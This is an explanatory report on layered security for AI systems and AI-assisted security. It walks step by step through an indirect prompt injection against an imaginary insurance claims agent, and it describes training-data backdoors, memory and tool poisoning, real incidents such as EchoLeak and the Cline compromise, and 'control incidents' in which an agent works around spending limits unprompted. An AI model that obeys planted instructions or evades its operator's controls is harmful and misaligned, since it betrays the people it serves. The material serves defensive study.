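# Defence in depth for AI systems: securing AI and using AI for security

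## What defence in depth means and the two roles AI plays in security

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several different controls, so that if one fails, the others can still protect it. Each control is called a layer. A layer might be a password, a rule that stops a program from opening certain files, or a person who reads the logs every morning. The idea is much older than computers. Security engineers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), which has two roles in security. Organisations run AI systems that attackers want to subvert, and they also rely on AI for a growing share of the work of keeping attackers out.

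### From giving ground to stacking barriers

In its military sense, defence in depth means deliberately giving up ground to weaken an attack. The commander holds the front thinly and keeps prepared positions and reserves well behind it, so that forces remain if the front line breaks. The enemy is allowed to advance until it spreads out and loses momentum, and then the defender strikes back. The Red Army fought the Battle of Kursk this way in 1943. It drew the German offensive into successive lines of prepared defences, which the Germans never fully broke through, and then counter-attacked. A country whose cities or factories are close to the border may be unable to use this strategy because it cannot give up that ground.

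Computing adopted the idea through a comparison with castles. In February 2000 the Joint Staff, the headquarters staff of the US military's most senior officers, published a brochure on protecting computer networks that drew on the history of fortification. An eleventh-century wooden keep on a mound could burn down. The stone keep of the twelfth century was sturdier, but its garrison could hardly fight back. By the thirteenth century builders had added a second curtain wall, a wet ditch and a strong gatehouse. The Joint Staff took two principles from this history: add and strengthen barriers, and give the defenders some means of hitting back. Together, these allowed a small garrison to hold off a much larger force. This appealed to the Joint Staff because it regarded every network connection as a possible way in.

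A general who yields ground plans for the outer line to fall, while a castle's builder wants it to hold, but both use layers of defence to gain time. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Defense in depth (computing)* describes the layers as slowing an attack so that defenders can detect it and respond. An intruder who has got into a mail server but still has to find a way to the payment system must keep working inside the network, and each step gives someone another chance to notice. The delay is less useful against an intruder who works quickly.

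*Defense in Depth*, an undated National Security Agency (NSA) paper that cites a glossary of September 2000, assumes that even the best security products have weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find one to exploit. The NSA, which gathers signals intelligence and protects the US government's own sensitive systems, therefore advised putting several mechanisms between the adversary and the target. Each should present a different obstacle and should detect attacks as well as block them. The agency reasoned that more obstacles would raise the attacker's risk of discovery and lower the odds of success, or make success too expensive.

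The NSA also paired a first line of defence with a second for each class of attack. Against a malicious insider, the first line is personnel checks and physical security, and the second is access controls and audit logs. Against someone who tampers with software before delivery, the first line is buying from a trusted developer and distributor, and the second is checks made while the program runs. The second line in each pair works by a different method from the first.

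The NSA and the Joint Staff give slightly different advice on how much the methods should vary between layers. The NSA's example of a layered defence was a pair of nested firewalls (programs or devices that block network traffic which breaks their rules), one at the outer boundary of the network and one further in, each with its own intrusion detection. The Joint Staff warned that using the same method on successive barriers may fail against a variety of attacks, and wanted the strengths of one safeguard to balance the weaknesses of another. This objection applies only partly to the NSA's example, because the inner firewall can apply finer rules. But if both firewalls are the same make, an attacker who has found a flaw in it may well get through both. Researchers have to measure whether the layers around an AI system fail independently, because they cannot tell this from the number of layers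 alone.

Layers also have drawbacks. The Joint Staff asked that security measures not conflict with each other or hamper the work they protect, and that commanders record any remaining risk. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents, pointed out that extra safety devices make a system more complicated, and that people who know a backup exists may take less care. Both military documents treat people and day-to-day operations as equal in importance to technology, so on this view good products that nobody maintains are a weak defence. The Joint Staff called people the central element.

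### What the layers do

Some layers prevent an attack, and others limit, reveal or repair its effects. Suppose a thief buys an employee's password. A second login step, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, may keep the thief out. If the thief still gets in, the account's permissions limit the damage because they give access to the marketing folder but not the payroll. A monitor detects the intrusion by flagging a login from an unfamiliar country. A password reset and a clean backup let the company recover.

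Containment and detection both matter only once prevention has failed, but they work differently. Restricted permissions limit what the thief can do even if nobody learns of the theft, so containment depends mostly on decisions the organisation made months before. Detection depends on the speed and attention of whoever receives the alert, because an alert limits nothing until somebody acts on it.

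Official schemes divide the work slightly differently. The NSA described protecting, detecting and reacting, and counted recovery as part of reacting. The Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose voluntary guidance many security teams follow, uses six functions. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists them as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern covers policy and responsibility, and Identify covers knowing what the organisation owns and what could go wrong with it. Containment is split between two functions. Limits that an organisation sets in advance belong under Protect, and cutting off an intruder during an attack belongs under Respond.

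### Language models, agents and the people who watch the network

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of one, from the text so far. The model receives all its input as the same kind of text, whether it comes from the company running the system, a customer or a document written by a stranger. This makes it possible to carry out prompt injection, an attack that places text where a model will read it in order to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

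An LLM on its own can only write. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as sending email or running code, with some autonomy. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the current official description of an agent, which typically has at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. In a common arrangement, the model writes a request, such as looking up a customer, and conventional software carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next step. This arrangement helps defenders because, although the model may be hard to predict, its requests have to pass through conventional software that can refuse them.

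The "super intelligence" in that title is the US government's official term for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaced "artificial intelligence" with the new term in government usage. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". American security documents from this autumn often use the new term for AI systems.

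A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence it or extract something from it. For a simple website, this might be the login page, the server and the administrator's account. If an agent has access to an inbox, its attack surface also includes anyone who can send it an email. In November, NIST (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI that concentrates on agents and indexes the attacks against them separately.

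An organisation's security operations centre (SOC) is usually the team that watches its systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks in progress. Monitoring software produces far more alerts than the team can study closely, and many are harmless. The team therefore starts with triage, which means deciding which alerts to investigate and in what order.

An imaginary insurance company shows how these ideas fit together. It runs an LLM-based claims agent that reads incoming email, looks up customer records, sends replies and issues refunds. Its SOC uses an AI triage assistant to rank alerts from the company's network for human analysts. A fraudster who wants money can reach the claims agent by emailing it. An intruder who wants the customer database would want the triage assistant to rank the relevant alerts last.

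### Secure, Defend and Thwart

AI plays two roles for the insurer, which has to protect the claims agent and uses the triage assistant as a security tool. Attackers also use AI, which changes what both systems have to withstand. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft that NIST released in December 2025, calls these three elements Secure, Defend and Thwart. In a slide presentation, NIST described them as securing the AI inside an enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI.

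Secure covers AI systems, the data and infrastructure behind them, and the other systems on which they rely. The draft's examples include insurers that use AI to set premiums and companies that use it to sort and summarise email. Megas and colleagues argued that existing security practice needs additions here because AI behaviour depends more on context than that of other software and is harder to predict, and its faults are harder to find and diagnose. Some of those faults are inherent in the model or its training data. An engineer who finds that a model sometimes obeys the wrong person may have no specific piece of code to correct, as a programmer usually does with a bug in a billing system. If that is right, safeguards inside the model will stay imperfect for some time, and the insurer needs safeguards outside it as well.

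Under Defend, AI helps the same people do more work or do it faster. It can sift large volumes of alerts for real threats and suggest what to do during an attack. At the end of 2025, some teams were also experimenting with groups of agents that look for attacks together, act against them and check one another's work. Megas and colleagues advised organisations to keep evaluating whether the tools were mature enough for their needs, which is sensible because people may never see the alerts that a tool filters out.

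Thwart covers attackers' use of AI. According to the draft, AI-enabled attacks are faster, larger in scale, easier to launch and more adaptable than others. Examples include fraudulent messages tailored to one victim, with faked audio or video; malware that evades detectors that look for known patterns; and agents that carry out successive stages of an intrusion by themselves. Megas and colleagues expected many such attacks to go undetected until defenders understood them better, so counts of reported cases are best read as a minimum.

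The draft treats the areas as overlapping, with each enabling the other two, as the insurer example shows. The triage assistant belongs to Defend, but it is also an AI system that reads material intruders can partly shape, so it needs securing too. If someone misleads it, the company becomes less able to notice attacks on its other systems, including the claims agent. The claims agent belongs to Secure, but much of the fraud that reaches its inbox may come from other people's language models, which Thwart covers. The company can also use what the SOC learns from those emails to decide which safeguards around the agent to strengthen. A company that gave each area to a separate team, with no contact between them, would miss most of these connections.

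"Ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three," Cuthill said in NIST's announcement. This is plainly true for Thwart, since a firm that uses no AI still receives AI-written fraud. It is less obvious for Secure, but a firm that builds no AI may still buy products that contain it, and the draft covers purchased systems as well as those built in-house.

Control incidents fall partly outside this scheme. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that violate its operator's policies or controls and that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. The insurer's agent would cause one if it worked around a spending limit without anyone prompting it, whereas a refund it paid because a fraudster emailed it instructions to do so would be the result of an attack. A limit on refunds or a monitor on the agent's actions may help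 with both.

### The argument for layering

The usual argument for applying defence in depth to AI is that no single AI safeguard is reliable, so organisations layer them. AI also makes both attackers and defenders faster.

Each part of this could turn out to be wrong, or true only in some cases. If someone trained a model that never obeyed a stranger's email, the insurer could let it issue refunds and spend much less on the safeguards around it. If the safeguards companies buy all tended to miss the same attacks, five of them would cost far more than one and protect the insurer little better. The claim about speed doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, which matters because much of the value of layered defence lies in delaying attackers. Suppose the insurer's inner barriers delay an intruder by two days. That is plenty if the SOC responds within an hour, but little use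 if an important alert goes unread for a week. An attacker with capable agents may cut the two days to a few hours, while a good triage assistant may cut the week to minutes. The insurer is safer only if its response time falls enough to fit within the remaining delay.

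## How AI systems are attacked

The insurer's claims agent depends on material that other people made or can change. A developer trained the agent's model on text written by strangers, the insurer's engineers downloaded software to run it, and customers and fraudsters write to its inbox every day. Anyone who can alter this material may be able to alter what the agent does. Where they tamper determines how much they control and how much the insurer can lose.

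The current official vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), the draft taxonomy that NIST released in November. It follows the new federal usage and uses "super intelligence (SI)" for AI. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A fraudster who emails the claims agent acts after deployment, wants money, can only send text and may know nothing about the software. Someone who corrupts the model's training data acts months earlier and may never contact the insurer. The draft's keywords include data poisoning, which corrupts what a model learns, and evasion, which alters an input so that the model misjudges it.

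The 2025 edition already covered agents, supply-chain attacks and indirect prompt injection, as Vassilev noted in slides about it. The new edition has a separate index for agents, which lets a company or regulator refer to a particular attack. NIST is taking comments until 18 December, and the categories may still change.

### Training data, model files and suppliers

An attacker can poison a model's training data by planting examples in it. The attacker may control only a few web pages or customer records. Suppose the insurer trains a model on its past claims to spot fraud, and a gang has spent a year filing small, believable claims that all contain the same odd phrase. Staff approved them, so the model may learn that the phrase marks an honest claim. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Tests that lack the trigger will probably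 miss it, and the company can't rely on the model in the cases the attacker cares about.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by when they take effect and which part of the system they hit. Backdoors are among the hardest to place in time, because the harmful behaviour stays in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until something triggers it.

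Most companies download model weights instead of training their own models. They also download code libraries and "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. An attacker who controls any of these downloads controls something the company runs. A malicious package can cause greater losses than poisoned data because it can run code with the access of whoever installed it, without having to mislead a model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, found attacks through skills and suppliers in 17 papers, about 17 per cent of those it covered.

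In January, a US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) separated the risks that agents share with other software from those that come from the model inside them. Malicious code packages are mostly a shared risk, and companies have long used measures such as digital signatures against them. Signatures help less with a backdoored model. A signature proves that the file came from the supplier, but the supplier may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

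### Prompt injection step by step

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the sources of the text that an agent's model reads. The agent starts with standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may also look up documents, and the result of every tool it uses is added to the text the model reads in the next round.

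These inputs deserve different amounts of trust. Wang and colleagues treat the developer's and user's instructions as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and training data and document databases as partly trusted. Developers put markers between parts of the input, but the model processes those markers as ordinary text, so an untrusted passage can imitate a trusted one.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions that conflict with the developer's and can see the reply. Early attackers used this method to obtain the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. The damage depends on what the system can reach on that user's behalf. For example, a chatbot exposes far more if it can search every customer's policy than if it can open only the user's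 own.

Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the system at all. The attacker leaves text where the agent will later find it. Against the insurer it would run like this:

1. A fraudster emails the company about a claim and includes a passage written for the agent.
2. The agent starts its usual work on the inbox and asks the mail software for new messages.
3. The mail software returns the email, which joins the insurer's own instructions in the model's input.
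4. The model continues the text. If the planted passage influences it more than the insurer's instructions do, it writes a request for a refund.
5. The payment software checks whether the agent may issue refunds. It may, so the money goes out.

The system did not check on whose behalf the agent was acting. The permission check at the last step worked as its programmers intended, and nobody stole a password or exploited a bug in the payment software.

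The same thing can happen with any document the agent retrieves. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. An attacker who can edit a web page or a shared file in that collection controls part of that input. The agent may then act on the attacker's text in a way that loses the company money, or send out secrets it has read elsewhere.

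A document can also do harm without containing any instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists malicious data injection separately from prompt injection. For example, an insurer's agent that receives a forged repair invoice could do exactly what the insurer asked and still pay the wrong amount. A detector that looks for planted instructions would miss the forgery because the invoice contains none.

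Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks, collected up to October 2025. Thirty studied attacks meant to make the system do the wrong thing, and only four studied attacks aimed mainly at secrets. In 28 of the papers, the attacker needed no access to the model's internals. These figures count research papers, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals attack. But Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents.

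### Memory, tools and other agents

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences or the outcome of an earlier task. An attacker who sends a message that plants a false note in this memory can influence later, unrelated work. *Agents of Chaos* describes poisoned memories that have no effect until a later task retrieves them. An analyst who investigates a bad refund in June may find nothing suspicious in June's emails if the message that caused it arrived in April.

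Planting a record in an agent's memory may not be difficult. Chu cites a 2025 attack called MINJA, in which an attacker who could only send the agent ordinary queries succeeded in planting records 98.2 per cent of the time. That figure measures only whether the record was stored, and a stored record does harm only if the agent later retrieves it and acts on it. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tested attacks that unfold across sessions, so a company has little basis for comparing defences against such attacks.

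Attackers can also target an agent through its tools. An agent learns what a tool does from its name and description, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Someone who runs or alters a tool can hide instructions in its description or put malicious code in the tool itself. Hidden instructions can work without any code running on the victim's machines. The attacker can obtain whatever the agent sends to the tool, and the instructions may also affect how the agent uses its other tools.

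When several agents work together, an attacker needs to mislead only one of them. Suppose the claims agent summarises each email for a separate payments agent. The payments agent never sees the fraudster's message, only an internal note stating that the claim is in order, so it has no obvious reason to doubt the claim. The damage spreads depending on which agents accept one another's output, so a company can limit the damage by making the payments agent check the claim against the original records.

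Researchers have paid less attention to these parts of the system, at least when attacks are slow. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid by system part and timescale. Slow attacks on groups of agents, their suppliers and their governance made up 6.3 per cent of the entries, although Chu considers these threats the most severe. One person did all the sorting, and the severity rating is a judgement, but the shortage of work on slow attacks is large enough that correcting some misclassified papers would not remove it.

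### Why the model has no boundary of its own

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language used for database commands. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor entered as a surname. A visitor who entered part of a command instead could then change what the database did, and sometimes read or alter everything in it.

Parameterised queries solved this problem. The programmer writes the command with an empty slot and passes the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value, even if it looks like a command, so nothing the visitor types can run as an instruction.

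In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned developers not to expect prompt injection to be cured the way SQL injection was. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter means the request as an instruction and the CV as data. The model only predicts the next token and doesn't make this distinction, and no part of the prompt is text that it can only treat as data.

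Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. These methods can make attacks harder, but none gives the guarantee that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection.

David C therefore suggested thinking of this as a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they themselves lack. The fraudster cannot issue refunds, but can trick the claims agent into issuing one. Programmers can normally fix this by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. A model has no dependable way to make this check, because the employer's request and the stranger's text reach it in the same form, which is why the NCSC calls it an "inherently confusable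 deputy". A company can reduce the chance of an attack and the harm it does, but David C advised that if the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit an LLM.

This argument is about how current models work, and it would not apply to a model with a truly separate channel for instructions. David C also hedged it, writing that there was "a good chance" that nobody would ever fully solve the problem. In June, NIST (2026) announced more general support for the argument, a mathematical proof that applies the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST cited the proof as a reason to keep monitoring and updating the security of AI systems after release.

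The NCSC's worry is based on the history of SQL injection. The technique was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites used databases but most had not yet protected them. Companies are now adding LLMs to their products at a similar stage of understanding.

### Building the boundary outside the model

The software that carries out the model's requests can apply fixed rules, so the model doesn't have to enforce the boundary itself. David C advised designers to concentrate more on such safeguards than on keeping malicious text away from the model. One rule the NCSC passed on is that an LLM reading a stranger's message should have only the stranger's privileges. The claims agent could then register a claim from an email, as any customer can, but could not pay it.

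Industry has reached much the same view. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarised responses to the US government's questions about agents. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, all wanted at least one control that follows fixed rules and operates outside the model. Some of these companies sell security products, but their proposal matches the NCSC's advice. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum noted that companies deploying agents can already use established measures such as isolated environments and restricted access.

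Agents are useful partly because they decide what to do after reading something. A programmer who writes a parameterised query knows the command in advance and leaves only the value open. But if an employee asks an agent to follow a supplier's setup guide, the commands are in the guide, so a strict boundary between commands and data would stop the agent from doing the task. The Record reported that the person who proposed the reduced-privilege rule accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

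Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a set of tests based on tasks like this, in which the user wants the agent to act on what it finds. They tried eight defences, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Many had looked good on earlier tests because they suppressed the material an agent reads, which doesn't hurt performance when the task doesn't depend on that material. So an outside boundary works best where the company can list the permitted actions beforehand, as the insurer can with refunds. Even there, it limits what the agent does but doesn't ensure that the agent's summary of a claim is true.

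### Incidents at Microsoft, Cline and Binance

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with instructions for Copilot planted in it. When the employee later asked Copilot about their work, Copilot could send confidential material to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past a detector for planted instructions, a filter on links and a restriction on which websites Copilot's interface could contact.

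Copilot thus had several layers, each with a weakness. According to Reddy and Gujral, it lacked a firm separation between email from outside and the company's internal documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such an attack can work on a widely used product, but it provides no evidence of actual losses. Its severity is also open to dispute, since Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

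A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data would have left from the provider's servers, so a company watching its own computers and network might not have noticed. ShadowLeak was also fixed in 2025, with no known victims.

Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, was compromised. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up an agent in December 2025 to sort problem reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run commands. The agent could not change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the process that published new versions, and an attacker could use this storage to reach the publishing credentials.

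The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January. Cline did nothing until Khan went public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong one, leaving an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relayed an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

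OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no theft of user data. For Cline's users, this was a supply-chain attack that probably began with a prompt injection. Cline confirmed the flaw and the misused credential, but the AI Incident Database describes the prompt injection that connects them only as reported. Whether or not the injection happened, several controls were missing. The agent could run commands, which it did not need to do to sort reports, the publishing process shared storage with it, and nobody tested whether the old credential still worked. Cline has since removed the agent, ended the sharing, replaced its long-lived publishing credentials and begun to verify that revoked credentials no longer work.

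The largest case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises the company's account. In September, attackers posing as recruiters persuaded an engineer to download a test assignment containing malware onto a work computer, and the computer's security software missed it. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, then used the tool to help compromise two more engineers' machines. One machine held a credential for deploying software. On 29 October, the attackers used this credential to run a malicious program, and Binance's wallets sent out the money within about four minutes.

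Binance did not explain how the attackers misused the AI tool, so the theft cannot be counted as a case of prompt injection. They may have used access that the first engineer already had. Either way, the tool let someone using one employee's computer reach two others. Binance has rebuilt the tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system, and replaced the compromised devices and credentials. The attackers took the money nine days after using the tool. Layered defences are meant to create this kind of delay, but Binance did not stop the attackers in that time.

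Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the hijacked AI tool was the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal listed the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and said that "None of it required a model". Segal's company sells a product for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, but the published sequence of events supports this view, so older precautions could have stopped the attack before the AI tool was involved. Segal recommended running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete.

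## Training models to resist malicious instructions

Fixed rules outside the model can block a fraudulent refund, but only after the model has submitted the request. To make such requests less likely, developers also train the model on attacks until it usually ignores them, which engineers call hardening. Hardening can't give a model the firm boundary between instructions and data that current models lack, but it can make attacks much less likely to succeed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an early benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which planted instructions succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. In September 2026 OpenAI measured a success rate of 0.21 per cent for its newest model, using a different set of attacks of its own.

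### Examples, ranks and rewards

The simplest way to harden a model is to train it on examples of the response the developer wants. An example for the insurer's claims agent would contain the agent's standing instructions, a customer's email with a planted instruction to issue a refund, and a response in which the agent registers the claim and ignores the planted instruction. Training adjusts the model's weights slightly to make this response more likely. After enough varied examples, the model should respond in the same way to planted instructions it has never seen. The change is spread across the weights, so the model contains no new rule that an engineer could read or check.

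Training examples have to be consistent about whose instructions take priority. OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy in 2024, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses it. System messages rank highest, followed by instructions from the developer building the product, then the user's instructions, and finally tool outputs. Software labels each part of the input with its rank, and the model is trained to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

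A model can still use information from low-ranked text. The claims agent can learn from the customer's email what happened to the car, although the email can't authorise a payment. The supplier's setup guide is harder to rank, because its authority comes from the employee who asked the agent to follow it, and the model has to judge which steps the employee would have wanted.

Developers can also let the model produce its own responses and reward the good ones. In preference training, a person or another model compares two responses, and developers train the model to favour the one that ignores the embedded command. Reinforcement learning gives each response a score instead. In some of OpenAI's exercises, the model receives a high-ranking instruction never to reveal a PIN, an attacker writes a lower-ranking message, and a program checks whether the PIN appears in the answer. Nobody has to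 write an ideal answer, so developers can produce such exercises in bulk.

Training also has to reward the model for completing its original task. A claims agent rewarded only for disobeying planted instructions could earn a perfect score by ignoring its inbox. OpenAI therefore rewarded its models for both resisting the attack and completing the original task.

### Rounds of attack and repair

Wallace and colleagues note that models trained on a fixed collection of attacks quickly overfit to its patterns and remain vulnerable to new attacks. Adversarial training addresses this by adding new attacks as the model learns to resist the old ones. OpenAI automated this process with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models.

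Each round began with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code. OpenAI's software paused the defending model just before it read outside material and let GPT-Red change a limited part of that material, such as one search result. GPT-Red could test attacks on the defender before submitting one. The software rejected any attack that altered things a real attacker couldn't reach, then let the defender continue and scored both models. Training updated both models' weights.

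The attacker's success rate fell as the defenders learned, and rose again when the attacker found a new approach. With only one defender to attack, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of tricks, so OpenAI trained it against many. In a controlled comparison, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against attackers whose weights never changed. Robustness also improved between product releases. On one difficult class of direct attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. This is weaker evidence for the method than the controlled comparison, because successive models differ in many other ways.

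GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which is more than most developers could devote to safety alone. Any loss of usefulness is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announced the project, reported no loss of normal capabilities, and OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.6 had begun to refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on tasks it had designed. An insurer would need to measure, on its own email, how often the agent mistakes a customer's genuine request to change a bank account for an attack.

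### Marking untrusted text

The insurer probably can't retrain a model it rents, but it can change the model's input. Its software could put markers around each incoming email and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. This technique, sometimes called spotlighting, works with almost any model and takes little time to set up or remove.

The effect of marking depends on how strongly the model already responds to such markers. The instruction hierarchy also relies on labels, but the developer has trained the model on many conflicts in which those labels determined the right answer. The model has had no such training on a marker that the insurer invents. Wang and colleagues found that defences working only on the text added little overhead but did not dependably protect against more sophisticated attacks. Marking is worth adding because its overhead is so low, but the insurer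 shouldn't give the agent more power because of it.

### Results from 2026

Developers publish prompt-injection test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's latest figures below come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and its earlier figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Anthropic's July results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, and its February results come from VentureBeat. Gray Swan, a security company, tests models with indirect injections, many of them collected in public competitions.

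| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August update) | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
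| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

The Opus 4.6 results are already old, but they show how much the setting matters. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but was usually compromised when it operated a computer through its screen. Added safeguards cut the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, which still left a better than even chance of success.

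Gray Swan's collection of attacks changes as it runs new competitions, so Opus 5 and Astra may not have faced the same attacks under the same conditions, and their results don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Comparisons within one developer's report are safer. The same 1,810 attacks succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra. The Decoder also gave Gray Swan figures of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 2.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The gap is small, but it suggests that resistance to injection doesn't simply follow from general ability.

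Attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. A true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent would be statistically compatible with that result even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, and attackers don't choose their methods at random.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the others. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

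1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At Astra's measured 0.21 per cent, the chance would be about 88 per cent. Sending 1,000 emails costs a fraudster almost nothing, so an insurer can't rely on the model alone if one bad payment would ruin it.

The meaning of a reported success rate depends on whether it counts scenarios or individual attempts. Digital Applied (2026) reported that adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Fable 5. If that is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the model is very robust. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, then by the formula, an attacker would have a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

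Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from late 2025, reports that very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on a single attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100. Given the single-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38 per cent within ten and 99 per cent within 100. The discrepancy is larger for Opus 4.6. Given its single-attempt rate of 17.8 per cent, the formula predicts 79 per cent within eight attempts, but the testers needed 200 to reach that level.

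The most likely explanation is that these averages mix weak scenarios with strong ones. In an extreme case, half the scenarios might fail on the first attempt and the other half never, so the average would be 50 per cent after one attempt and still 50 per cent after a thousand. This is little reassurance to a company with a single agent, because its agent may be one of the weak cases.

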